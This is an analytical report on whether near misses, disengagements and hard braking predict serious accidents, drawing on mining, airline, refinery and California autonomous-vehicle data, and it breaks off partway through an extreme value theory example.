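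A company's injury rate can vary widely by chance. One recordable injury in 200,000 hours is a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries over the next 200,000 hours, its rate has doubled without good evidence that anything has changed. Establishing that a rate of 1.0 lies between 0.95 and 1.05 takes about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

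They then used each company's past rates to predict its later ones. They judged 96% to 98% of the variation to be random and found that reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between recordable rates and deaths.

The finding on deaths has two weaknesses. Hallowell and colleagues report 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would take about 109 million full-time employees 15 years. Ten construction companies cannot have employed that many people, so the figure probably has the wrong units. They also don't state how many deaths the companies had. If there were few, chance could have hidden a real link between injuries and deaths, as it would among small driverless fleets. The noise in the recordable rate doesn't depend on their dataset, however, because it follows from the Poisson distribution. A company with only a few recordable injuries a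 year will struggle to predict its own injury rate, let alone its deaths.

### Serious potential

The recordable rate has another defect that more data wouldn't fix. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a lost hand, and a steel beam that lands a foot from someone's head doesn't count at all. Safety researchers therefore distinguish an event's outcome from its serious potential, meaning whether it could have killed or badly hurt someone in slightly different circumstances.

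The mining records show how much potential varies. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, broke down the same data by cause. Multiplying their percentages by the totals gives approximate severity ratios:

| Cause | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Deaths | Such injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar) | 10,000 | 223 | 45 |
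| Roof falls | 3,400 | 68 | 50 |
| Machinery | 11,300 | 145 | 78 |
| Slips and falls | 24,600 | 76 | 325 |
| Handling materials | 33,600 | 10 at most | 3,300 at least |

Handling materials caused a third of the injuries that led to lost workdays but almost none of the deaths. Teaching miners to lift properly might therefore greatly reduce a mine's injury count while preventing very few deaths. The ratio of deaths to lost-workday injuries was more than 70 times as high for powered haulage as for handling materials. These ratios don't measure the probability that a minor accident will escalate, but they explain why the ordinary injury count predicted deaths so poorly.

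Handling materials also caused 46% of the permanently disabling injuries, which makes the strongest predictor in Yorio and Moore's table harder to interpret. A heavy load that costs a worker a finger is not the kind of hazard that usually kills miners. If these injuries predict deaths anyway, the reason may be that badly run mines have more of both.

The best defence of the triangle is that it can hold within one kind of accident. Heinrich's second edition similarly described the 330 accidents as being of the same kind. Manuele criticises the triangle but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a high-energy source, such as a moving vehicle or an electrical contact. The evidence on whether minor and severe accidents share causes is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found similar causes, and another study that found different ones.

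Energy is an attractive test because an inspector can assess it before anyone gets hurt. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) propose that companies check whether each high-energy hazard has a working control, instead of relying on injury rates. For cars, the obvious analogue is speed, since kinetic energy rises with its square and a car at 40 mph has 400 times the energy it has at 2 mph. Speed would be a useful but incomplete filter, as the 2 mph injury crash in Austin showed.

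### Airlines

Aviation regulators have far more incidents than crashes to study, and in 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration compared the major American airlines partly by their rates of accidents and incidents. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether such rates were related to the danger to passengers. They measured danger as the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2.

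One study correlated each airline's death risk with its rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower death risk, and the correlation was more negative for more severe events.

These correlations are weak evidence. There were only ten or so major airlines, and with ten data points a correlation must be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero. Fatal crashes were also so rare that the differences between airlines may have been luck. The established domestic airlines had 15 accidents with passenger deaths between 1987 and 1996, and USAir accounted for more than half of the total risk. Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance that one airline would come out that badly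 even if all were equally safe. If they were equally safe, no statistic could have predicted which would have more deaths. USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines' in the previous decade, so past death risk was a poor predictor too.

The trend over time is stronger evidence against using accident and incident counts as a leading indicator. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights doubled on the major domestic airlines, while the death risk fell to a third of its earlier level. More thorough reporting could explain part of the increase, but a regulator who took the rise as a warning would still have been wrong.

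One proposed remedy for airlines is to weight each event by how deadly it could have been. Analysts would score each event by the average fraction of passengers who died in very similar past events, regardless of its own outcome, then add up the scores. This would adjust the total for luck. The method would work like the escalation model, with weights based on historical outcomes. It would need enough similar past events, which a new kind of aircraft or a driverless car doesn't have.

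### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. Shortly after 1 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet deep in the 170-foot tower, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

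The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concluded that a very low personal injury rate had misled BP about the danger. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls. Preventing a tower from overflowing is a matter of process safety, which depends on things like gauges, valves and maintenance. BP judged and rewarded managers by the injury rate, and it raised site bonuses even though three people had died at the refinery in 2004. The federal workplace regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

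Texas City also had many relevant minor events. Flammable material had escaped from the same blowdown stack in eight earlier incidents. BP had no database record of three of these, recorded five as environmental releases, and investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. An internal plan written that year acknowledged that the site was not reporting every incident because people feared the consequences, so the low counts were suspect.

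Even a complete count of those start-ups might not have forecast the explosion. Overfilling was normal at Texas City, so the count may not have risen before March 2005, and dozens of refineries may have overfilled towers for years without a fire. Estimating how often overfilling leads to an explosion would require the same records from refineries that never had one. But an engineer who investigated just one of those start-ups could have found that operators routinely filled a tower past the point where they could tell how full it was, and that any overflow would go to a stack with no flare to burn it off.

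### Learning from near misses

Barnett and Wang rejected non-fatal events as a measure of airline safety, but still thought that safety professionals should learn whatever they could from each one. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether airlines do so, using data from 1990 to 2007. Its regression compared each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines don't affect the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning.

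This kind of learning may also help explain why counts of near misses predict accidents poorly. If an airline has several near misses and fixes the faults behind them, it will have fewer accidents later than its record would suggest. The more people learn from near misses, the weaker the correlation with later accidents should be. A low or negative correlation can therefore mean that a reporting system works, but it can also mean that the near misses were never relevant to accidents.

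Airlines failed to learn from events such as malfunctioning cockpit displays, false alarms and congestion on taxiways, according to The Enterprise. People tend to read such episodes as successes because nothing bad happened. *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, an account of the study from Georgetown McDonough School of Business, gives an example from airport surveillance data. In one month, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis, and none collided. Memphis's rate per interaction between aircraft was nearly four times Atlanta's. Madsen and colleagues ask whether an airport with many close encounters is more dangerous or just better at keeping aircraft close together safely, which the counts alone cannot show.

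Before the Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 accident, people had decided too early that a risky kind of landing approach was acceptable. On March 5, 2000, the flight's pilots made a steep, fast approach, which pilots called a "slam dunk", to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft ran off the end, broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had worked before, and each safe landing had made them seem more acceptable.

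## What did California's disengagement reports measure, and did they predict crashes?

Companies that test driverless cars have near misses too, and for eleven years California collected reports of some of them. After the state began allowing test cars on public roads in 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to file a yearly report of its disengagements, which the DMV published. Journalists and advocacy groups ranked companies using these reports, which researchers also compared with the state's crash reports.

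### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode either after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. In a car with no driver, the second condition applied when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to turn the system off.

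A test driver who took the wheel to park at the end of a shift did not have to report it. Precautionary takeovers were harder to classify. A driver who braked because a pedestrian might step out could not know whether the car would have stopped by itself, but the company still had to decide whether safety had "required" the takeover.

Each report covered December 1 to November 30. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also reported each car's autonomous miles by month, but the rule did not require it to break them down by type of road, so the reports cannot be used to calculate its disengagements per mile on city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe,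 lists the missing breakdown among the data's limits.

The rule also did not cover simulation, private roads, other states or any system below Level 3, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Aurora, a self-driving company, ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day around 2020, according to Claims Journal, but drove only 13,429 autonomous miles in 2019. Arizona and Florida attracted test fleets partly because they had no disclosure requirements. For 2019, Tesla reported only one 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one disengagement every four miles.

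The reports' largest omission was commercial service, which runs under a separate deployment permit that did not require companies to report disengagements. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper, says that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or more than 20 million a year. Waymo's last disengagement report covered 3.3 million miles. As a company's service matures, its routine miles probably drop out of the reports, leaving its testing of new software and unfamiliar streets.

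### The last report

The final report covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, a press release from a Californian advocacy group, picks out three companies:

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
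| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Nuro supplies the driving system for a robotaxi that Uber plans to launch. Its disengagement rate roughly tripled in a year. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2.5-fold to 4-fold if disengagements are independent. But the cause could be worse software, harder streets, a new vehicle or more cautious test drivers, and the totals look the same in each case.

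Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, so at a constant rate a car would have a 34% chance of covering any given 700 miles without one. But Consumer Watchdog, which used the figures to argue against letting Nuro's cars carry passengers, told readers that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. The DMV had warned in its announcement that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

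### How often a disengagement ended in a crash

The most-cited study of the early reports is *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues. They extracted data from scanned reports by 12 companies, covering September 2014 to November 2016. The cars drove 1.1 million autonomous miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, or about one crash for every 127 disengagements.

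This figure is all the crashes divided by all the disengagements. Many people misread it as the chance that a disengagement leads to a crash, and Banerjee and colleagues themselves describe it that way at one point. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite the same study as finding that only 23% of the crashes involved a disengagement. If so, about ten of the 5,328 disengagements led to a crash, or roughly one in 530. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, calculated one crash per 178 disengagements from data that ran into 2017, but their figure may also count crashes that involved no disengagement.

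Neither percentage is the chance that the car would have crashed without help, because a test driver had just taken over in most of these events. That chance matters much more for a driverless service, and it can't be calculated from the reports. *Safety Case Templates* puts the lowest disengagement rate of 2019 at 76 per million miles, against about 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars in 2018. Without a test driver, the car with that disengagement rate would crash about as often as human drivers if about 6% of its disengagements would have become crashes and it had no other crashes. If the share were 30%, it would crash about five times as often as they do.

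A disengagement can also precede a crash without being a warning of it. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped, so the test driver took over and braked. A car changing lanes behind then rear-ended it. The takeover was a precaution, but it may have contributed to the collision. In an October 2021 crash, the disengagement itself was the fault. A diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car mistook a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, so the driving system shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign.

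Song and colleagues studied the order of events in 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and in those cases the next event was a collision 68% of the time. The sample contains only crashes, so the 68% doesn't measure how often a disengagement leads to a crash. The other 76% of crashes are more useful, because the car was still in autonomous mode at impact and nothing that California counted as a disengagement had occurred in the moments before.

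### Did companies with more disengagements crash more?

A company's disengagement rate could still indicate how dangerous its vehicles are overall, even if few crashes begin with a disengagement. This table gives a rough check using figures from Banerjee and colleagues. It combines their two reporting periods and omits companies with almost no data.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Crashes |
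|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (then Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 29 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 17 | 0 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 28 | 14 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 24 | 1 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 564 | 0 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 1,078 | 0 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 | 0 |

Mercedes-Benz and Bosch reported 64% of all the disengagements while driving 0.4% of the miles, and neither had a crash. If they had crashed as often per disengagement as Waymo did, they would have had about 185 crashes between them. At Waymo's crash rate per mile, the expected number would have been 0.1. The overall figure of one crash per 127 disengagements therefore mostly reflects how many events these two small testing programmes chose to log, rather than a property of driverless cars.

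Delphi, Nissan and Cruise had nearly the same disengagement rate, but Cruise had 14 crashes in 10,000 miles and Delphi had one in almost 20,000. Song and colleagues found only 21 crashes in 2015 and 2016 in which the car had been driving itself, half of Banerjee's total of 42. Some of Banerjee's crashes therefore probably happened under human control or after November 2016, which may exaggerate Cruise's crash rate in particular.

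Waymo's crash rate also did not fall as its disengagements did. Between the first and second reporting periods, its disengagements fell from 0.80 to 0.19 per 1,000 miles, while its crashes went from 9 in 424,000 miles to 16 in 636,000, a slightly higher rate. If crashes had fallen in proportion to disengagements, Waymo would have had about three in the second period. Some of the 16 may belong to a later date, but the larger dataset used by Song and colleagues shows the same pattern. In that dataset, 2019 accounted for 43% of the test miles driven over five years and 43% of the crashes, so the crash rate that year was about the same as the five-year average, even though Waymo had gone from 1,244 miles per disengagement to 13,219.

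The most likely reason is that the two measures depend on different things. Of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied, 62% were rear-end collisions, and the automated car was stationary in 41%. Better software may greatly reduce the need for takeovers without preventing many crashes in which another driver hits a stopped car. Cruise may also have driven a larger share of its miles in dense traffic as it expanded in San Francisco.

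### What the regressions could not show

Several teams have fitted statistical models to the reports, but none of the models in the review by Song and colleagues uses a company's disengagement rate in one year to predict its crashes in the next, as Yorio and Moore did with injuries and deaths in mines. According to the review, some models take a set of crashes and estimate which conditions made them more severe or more likely to be rear-end collisions. For example, injuries were more common when the other vehicle was moving faster or the weather was not clear. Other models take a set of disengagements and estimate what made the system, rather than the driver, start them.

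Several studies found that miles driven correlate strongly with both disengagements and crashes, mainly because more driving gives more opportunities for either. Banerjee and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.87 between a car's disengagements per mile and its cumulative miles (both on a logarithmic scale), and take it as evidence that companies were steadily improving. Part of this correlation arises because miles appear in both quantities, and part because Waymo had both the most miles and one of the lowest rates. A later review in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites newer work in which accumulated miles had less influence on disengagements, and reports that disengagements started by the system had become rarer while those started by drivers had not.

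The data would have limited even a better model. Waymo and Cruise had 94% of the crashes in Song and colleagues' sample, so any comparison between companies would mostly compare those two. Only 12% of the crashes, or about 20, involved an injury, and the reports did not separate minor injuries from serious ones. Most of the collisions happened at a relative speed below 10 mph. Even a strong correlation would have mostly linked one kind of minor event to another, because the sample included few serious failures.

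One finding suggests that disengagements could become riskier as they become rarer. Until 2017, companies reported how long test drivers took to assume control after an alert. The average was 0.85 seconds, and Banerjee and colleagues found that the time grew as the miles accumulated. They interpret this as drivers becoming less alert as the system improved. The evidence is weak, since the correlations were only 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, and Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours.

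### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

The best-known comparison is between Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. By 2019 their disengagement rates were almost the same, at 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) gives both companies a rate of around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years to November 2019. But Song and colleagues calculate that between 2015 and 2019 Cruise had 67 crashes per million test miles, more than four times Waymo's 15.

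Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in suburbs and on freeways, so the gap does not prove that Cruise's software was worse. Still, disengagements would have predicted no difference in collisions between the two fleets.

In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path, and Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver. The crash shows that a good disengagement rate does not rule out a serious failure. It is much weaker evidence that the rate is unrelated to risk, because the 2019 figures were four years old by then, Cruise's software had changed, and the reports did not cover commercial service.

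California's reports did not include driving in Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. They therefore can't support the claim, often made about Uber, that its cars needed a lot of help before the fatal crash. The data that Banerjee and colleagues collected up to 2016 include one Uber crash but no Uber miles or disengagements.

Better figures for both companies would do little to show whether disengagement rates predict crashes. If the rates were unrelated to crash risk, the company with the worse rate would still have the first serious crash in half of two-company comparisons, and two comparisons would both appear to confirm the measure a quarter of the time. A useful measure can also fail in a single case. If one company's cars are half as dangerous per mile as a rival's but drive three times as far, the safer company has a 60% chance of having the first serious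 crash.

### The criticisms

The most prominent critics of the reports were the companies. When the 2019 figures came out, Waymo wrote on Twitter that disengagements revealed nothing useful about what its driving system could do or how it compared with competitors' systems. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, had written a month earlier that the reports were "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", and called it a myth that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested that companies and regulators review large amounts of raw video instead.

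Both companies had an interest in discouraging outside comparisons, but they also had two of the best rates among the large testing fleets that year, so they were not merely excusing poor results.

Their strongest point is that companies decided what counted. In the early data, Bosch and Cruise labelled all their disengagements planned tests, although Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the disengagements had happened naturally. Volkswagen attributed all of its disengagements to the system, and Waymo about half. Apple went from one mile per disengagement to about 118 in one year while sharply cutting its test miles. Its software may have improved a lot, but a gain that large probably also reflects a change in where the cars drove or what Apple counted.

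Companies also trained test drivers to take over before a situation became dangerous, so the company that trained its drivers most carefully could easily have the worst disengagement figure. Routes affect the figures too, because crowded city streets produce more takeovers than freeways. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive thought the remedy was standard rules for when a driver should take control.

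Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before leading Aurora, argued that the measure created an "odd incentive" for drivers. A driver who knows that the company is watching the disengagement rate may hesitate to switch on autonomous mode before a difficult junction. This is less immediately dangerous than taking over late, since a human drives through the junction. But it removes the hardest miles from the data, so the rate improves even though the system has not.

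The transportation lawyer Jim McPherson thought that some of the objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because companies that complained about missing context were not explaining their own disengagements adequately. The rule already required a description of each one. Claims Journal made the main case for keeping the reports, that they were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. That defence has weakened since 2020 because federal crash reports now exist, although those record collisions and not the takeovers that prevented them.

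### Why California ended the reports

The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 that would have kept disengagement reporting. Companies objected, and in December the department accepted their recommendation to drop it. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and saw no connection between them and safety. Companies said they now relied on more direct indicators, such as collision rates relative to a human benchmark. The department finalized the new rules on April 28, 2026.

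In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV wrote that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, especially with a test driver aboard, and so are the least directly linked to safety of the measures it was considering. Its explanation relies on companies' comments and cites no analysis of the eleven years of reports the DMV had collected. The published studies would have given its position some support, at least for minor crashes.

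Part of the DMV's reasoning for abolishing the reports is inaccurate. Its final statement says that the old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the legal definition covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safety. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, the DMV could have enforced or clarified its definition instead.

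Companies must now report stalled driverless cars, some hard braking, and takeovers in which the test driver was responding to a system failure. The rule defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This should remove many uninformative events, but many others will be hard to classify. Banerjee and colleagues traced 64% of early disengagements to the machine-learning software that perceives the road and plans the car's movements. When such software misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver brakes, every component may be working as designed. Companies still decide whether that counts as a malfunction, as they did under the old rule, and if they decide it doesn't, the new reports will omit some of the events most likely to matter once the test driver is gone.

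The DMV also left no overlap between the two systems. The last disengagement report ends in November 2025, and reporting under the new rules began 120 days after they took effect. One year of both counts would have shown what share of each company's disengagements were system failures. Without it, nobody outside the companies can connect the old series to the new one.

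## Do hard braking and near misses predict crashes?

California's DMV abolished disengagement reports because it thought they were too loosely connected to safety. It now collects several narrower counts of minor events, and hard braking has the most research behind it.

### What California counts now

Companies must send the state their crash reports in the federal format. What else they report depends on their permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

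| Event or quantity | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not reported |
| System failures that made a human take over | Monthly | Not reported | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | Not reported | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices of violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

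A car counts as stuck if it stops in an active lane and a human has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on rail tracks. Those details help distinguish dangerous stops from inconvenient ones, but the count also includes stops that have little to do with driving skill. The California Assembly's background paper mentions a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped because the traffic signals had gone out, and activists who immobilised cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

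Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. This is the only measure in the table for which someone outside the company decides what counts, though the number of notices will depend on where the police are looking.

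Hard braking has the most exact definition. On public roads where the limit is 35 mph or higher, the California DMV requires companies to report any braking in autonomous mode that stays above 5 m/s² for half a second or longer and slows the car by 3 metres per second (6.7 mph) or more. A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half a g, enough to slide a bag off a seat.

California DMV's first proposal, in April 2025, had almost the same trigger (0.5 g, with a 7 mph drop in one second) but covered every public road. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* supported the trigger with evidence about human drivers. A 2021 analysis of the SHRP2 data found that 0.47 g was the best threshold for identifying problem drivers, and American Family Insurance found that drivers who braked hard more often were more likely to have an accident.

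The California DMV added the 35 mph threshold for reporting hard braking after companies commented. It explained that hard braking may be the right response to a hazard, so reports of harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public. It also said that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. That reasoning fits rear-end collisions, but the default speed limit in California's business and residential districts is 25 mph, so the rule leaves out most of the streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians.

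The limit also distorts hard-braking rates, because companies report braking only on roads of 35 mph or more but report their miles on all roads together. Suppose that two fleets each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on these faster roads. If one drives 80% of its miles on them and the other 20%, the first fleet's rate, calculated from the published figures, will be four times as high. The braking reports include coordinates, which show where the events happened but not how many miles the fleet drove there.

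The braking rule exempts commercial service, so it leaves out more than 20 million miles of Waymo's driving a year. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies seeking changes to their driverless testing permits explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. The DMV considered this too laborious, though it can still ask about individual incidents. Those explanations would have been the best evidence on whether a single event had revealed a dangerous fault.

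Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, so by early December companies owed braking reports only through the end of October. If companies kept up the previous year's pace of about 750,000 test miles a month, average human drivers would have had one or two reported injuries over the distance tested in that period. It was therefore too early to compare patterns in the braking data with injuries.

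### Where people brake and where they crash

Human drivers provide far more data. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. The team, mostly from Google, recorded hard braking in September 2025 by cars using Android Auto, Google's system for connecting a phone to a car. They matched it with ten years of police-reported crashes, 1.3 million on about 100,000 road segments in California and 428,000 on 65,500 segments in Virginia. The study does not give its threshold for hard braking.

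Hard braking is certainly plentiful. The researchers observed it on 18 times as many segments as had reported crashes. Dividing their average braking rates by their average crash rates shows how many hard-braking events there were for each crash. (The published braking rates have only one significant figure, so the ratios are rough.)

| Type of road | California: hard braking per 1,000 miles | California: crashes per million miles | California: hard braking per crash | Virginia: hard braking per crash |
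|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30 | 7.5 | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Arterial roads | 30 | 7.0 | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Highways with junctions | 20 | 6.2 | 3,200 | 300 |
| Freeways | 3 | 5.1 | 600 | 1,400 |

The Virginian figure for highways with junctions is so far from the others that the published rate may contain a misprint. Even without that figure, the ratio of hard braking to crashes varies about sevenfold. Californians brake hard a tenth as often per mile on freeways as on local roads, but they crash two-thirds as often. A robotaxi company that moved its cars from local roads to freeways could therefore report a large fall in hard braking with a much smaller fall in crashes.

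Li and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling for the type of road. They used a negative binomial model, which resembles the Poisson distribution but allows crash counts to vary more than chance alone would produce. The expected number of crashes on a segment is

traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)

where the x's are the segment's hard-braking rate, road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, bends, and whether it contains a ramp. The first three terms measure exposure, and each β shows how a feature multiplies the crash rate when the others stay the same.

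The coefficient on hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007). The results table gives the predictor as the logarithm of the braking rate. If that is the natural logarithm, a road with twice the hard braking of a similar road has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both effects are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a very small effect can be significant. The researchers suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits might explain the difference between the states, but they did not test these explanations.

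The paper's case study shows how little the Californian coefficient for hard braking adds. It covers a short stretch of US-101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where traffic merging from one freeway crosses traffic leaving for another within 100 metres. The stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times as much hard braking as the average Californian freeway. In the model, 70 times as much hard braking goes with only about 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp, which an engineer could see on a map, multiplies the expected number by 3.5.

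These coefficients may underestimate the true relationship. One month is a short time to measure braking on a quiet road, and Google adds random noise to the data to protect drivers' privacy. Random error in a predictor generally pulls its coefficient towards zero.

Other features of the study limit what it can show about forecasting. The braking data are more recent than nearly all the crashes, so the researchers did not test whether a rise in hard braking comes before a rise in crashes. They acknowledge that their design can detect only a link with stable features, such as road layout. They also pooled police-reported crashes of every severity, very few of which are fatal.

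Most importantly, the study compares roads, not drivers. If people brake and crash more at a certain junction, the junction is probably dangerous, but this doesn't mean that a robotaxi fleet that brakes harder there is more likely to crash than another fleet using the same junction. The data could still help compare fleets by providing a human benchmark for hard braking on the exact roads a fleet uses, if the company published its miles by road.

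A robotaxi's hard braking may also have different causes from a person's. People often brake hard because they noticed something late, which is why insurers are interested in hard braking. An automated car may do so because it noticed a hazard late, another driver cut in, or it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Braking for a shadow is itself dangerous, because the car may be hit from behind. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and were hit from behind, and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled and corrected the software. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, so false alarms matter. But less hard braking doesn't always mean a safer fleet, since the cars could also brake less because they had become worse at noticing pedestrians.

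### How near is a near miss?

Hard braking records how a driver responded, and so it includes overreactions. Traffic researchers have therefore developed measures of how close two road users came to colliding. The most common is time to collision, the time until they would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), 20 metres from a stopped van, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), 40 metres away, has the same time to collision but is in more danger. The deceleration needed to stop in time is v²/2d, where v is the closing speed and d the distance. The slower car needs 2.5 m/s² and the faster one 5 m/s². If each driver hesitates for a second, the slower car needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking but feasible. The faster car needs 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres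 can usually manage on a dry road. Braking at 8 m/s², it would hit the van at about 20 mph.

Time to collision also misses some close calls. If a cyclist crosses in front of a car and clears its path 0.8 seconds before the car arrives, the two may never have been on a collision course, in which case time to collision is undefined. Researchers then use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, which here is 0.8 seconds.

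California's braking reports contain enough information for some of these calculations. For each event, the company gives the type of object that triggered the braking (another vehicle, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an object on the road or roadside, or nothing recognised), the distance to it, the closing speed, and the highest braking rate. Suppose that a car brakes at 7 m/s² for an object 20 metres away at a closing speed of 10 m/s. It needed only 2.5 m/s², so the car probably overreacted. If the object had been 12 metres away at a closing speed of 12 m/s, the car would have needed 6 m/s², so it noticed the danger late or something moved suddenly into its path. (Both calculations assume that the object itself did not speed up or slow down.)

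An analyst could use this method to separate likely false alarms from real close calls, which would be much more informative than the total. But the data describe the moment braking was triggered, so they don't show how close the car came to the object.

### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

Extreme value theory can predict the number of crashes from measurements of how close vehicles came to colliding. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of ordinary high water. In traffic, the equivalent of that flood is a crash, when the time to collision reaches zero.

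One common version has four steps. The numbers below are invented.

1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter over a million miles.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it. Suppose that there are 2,000.
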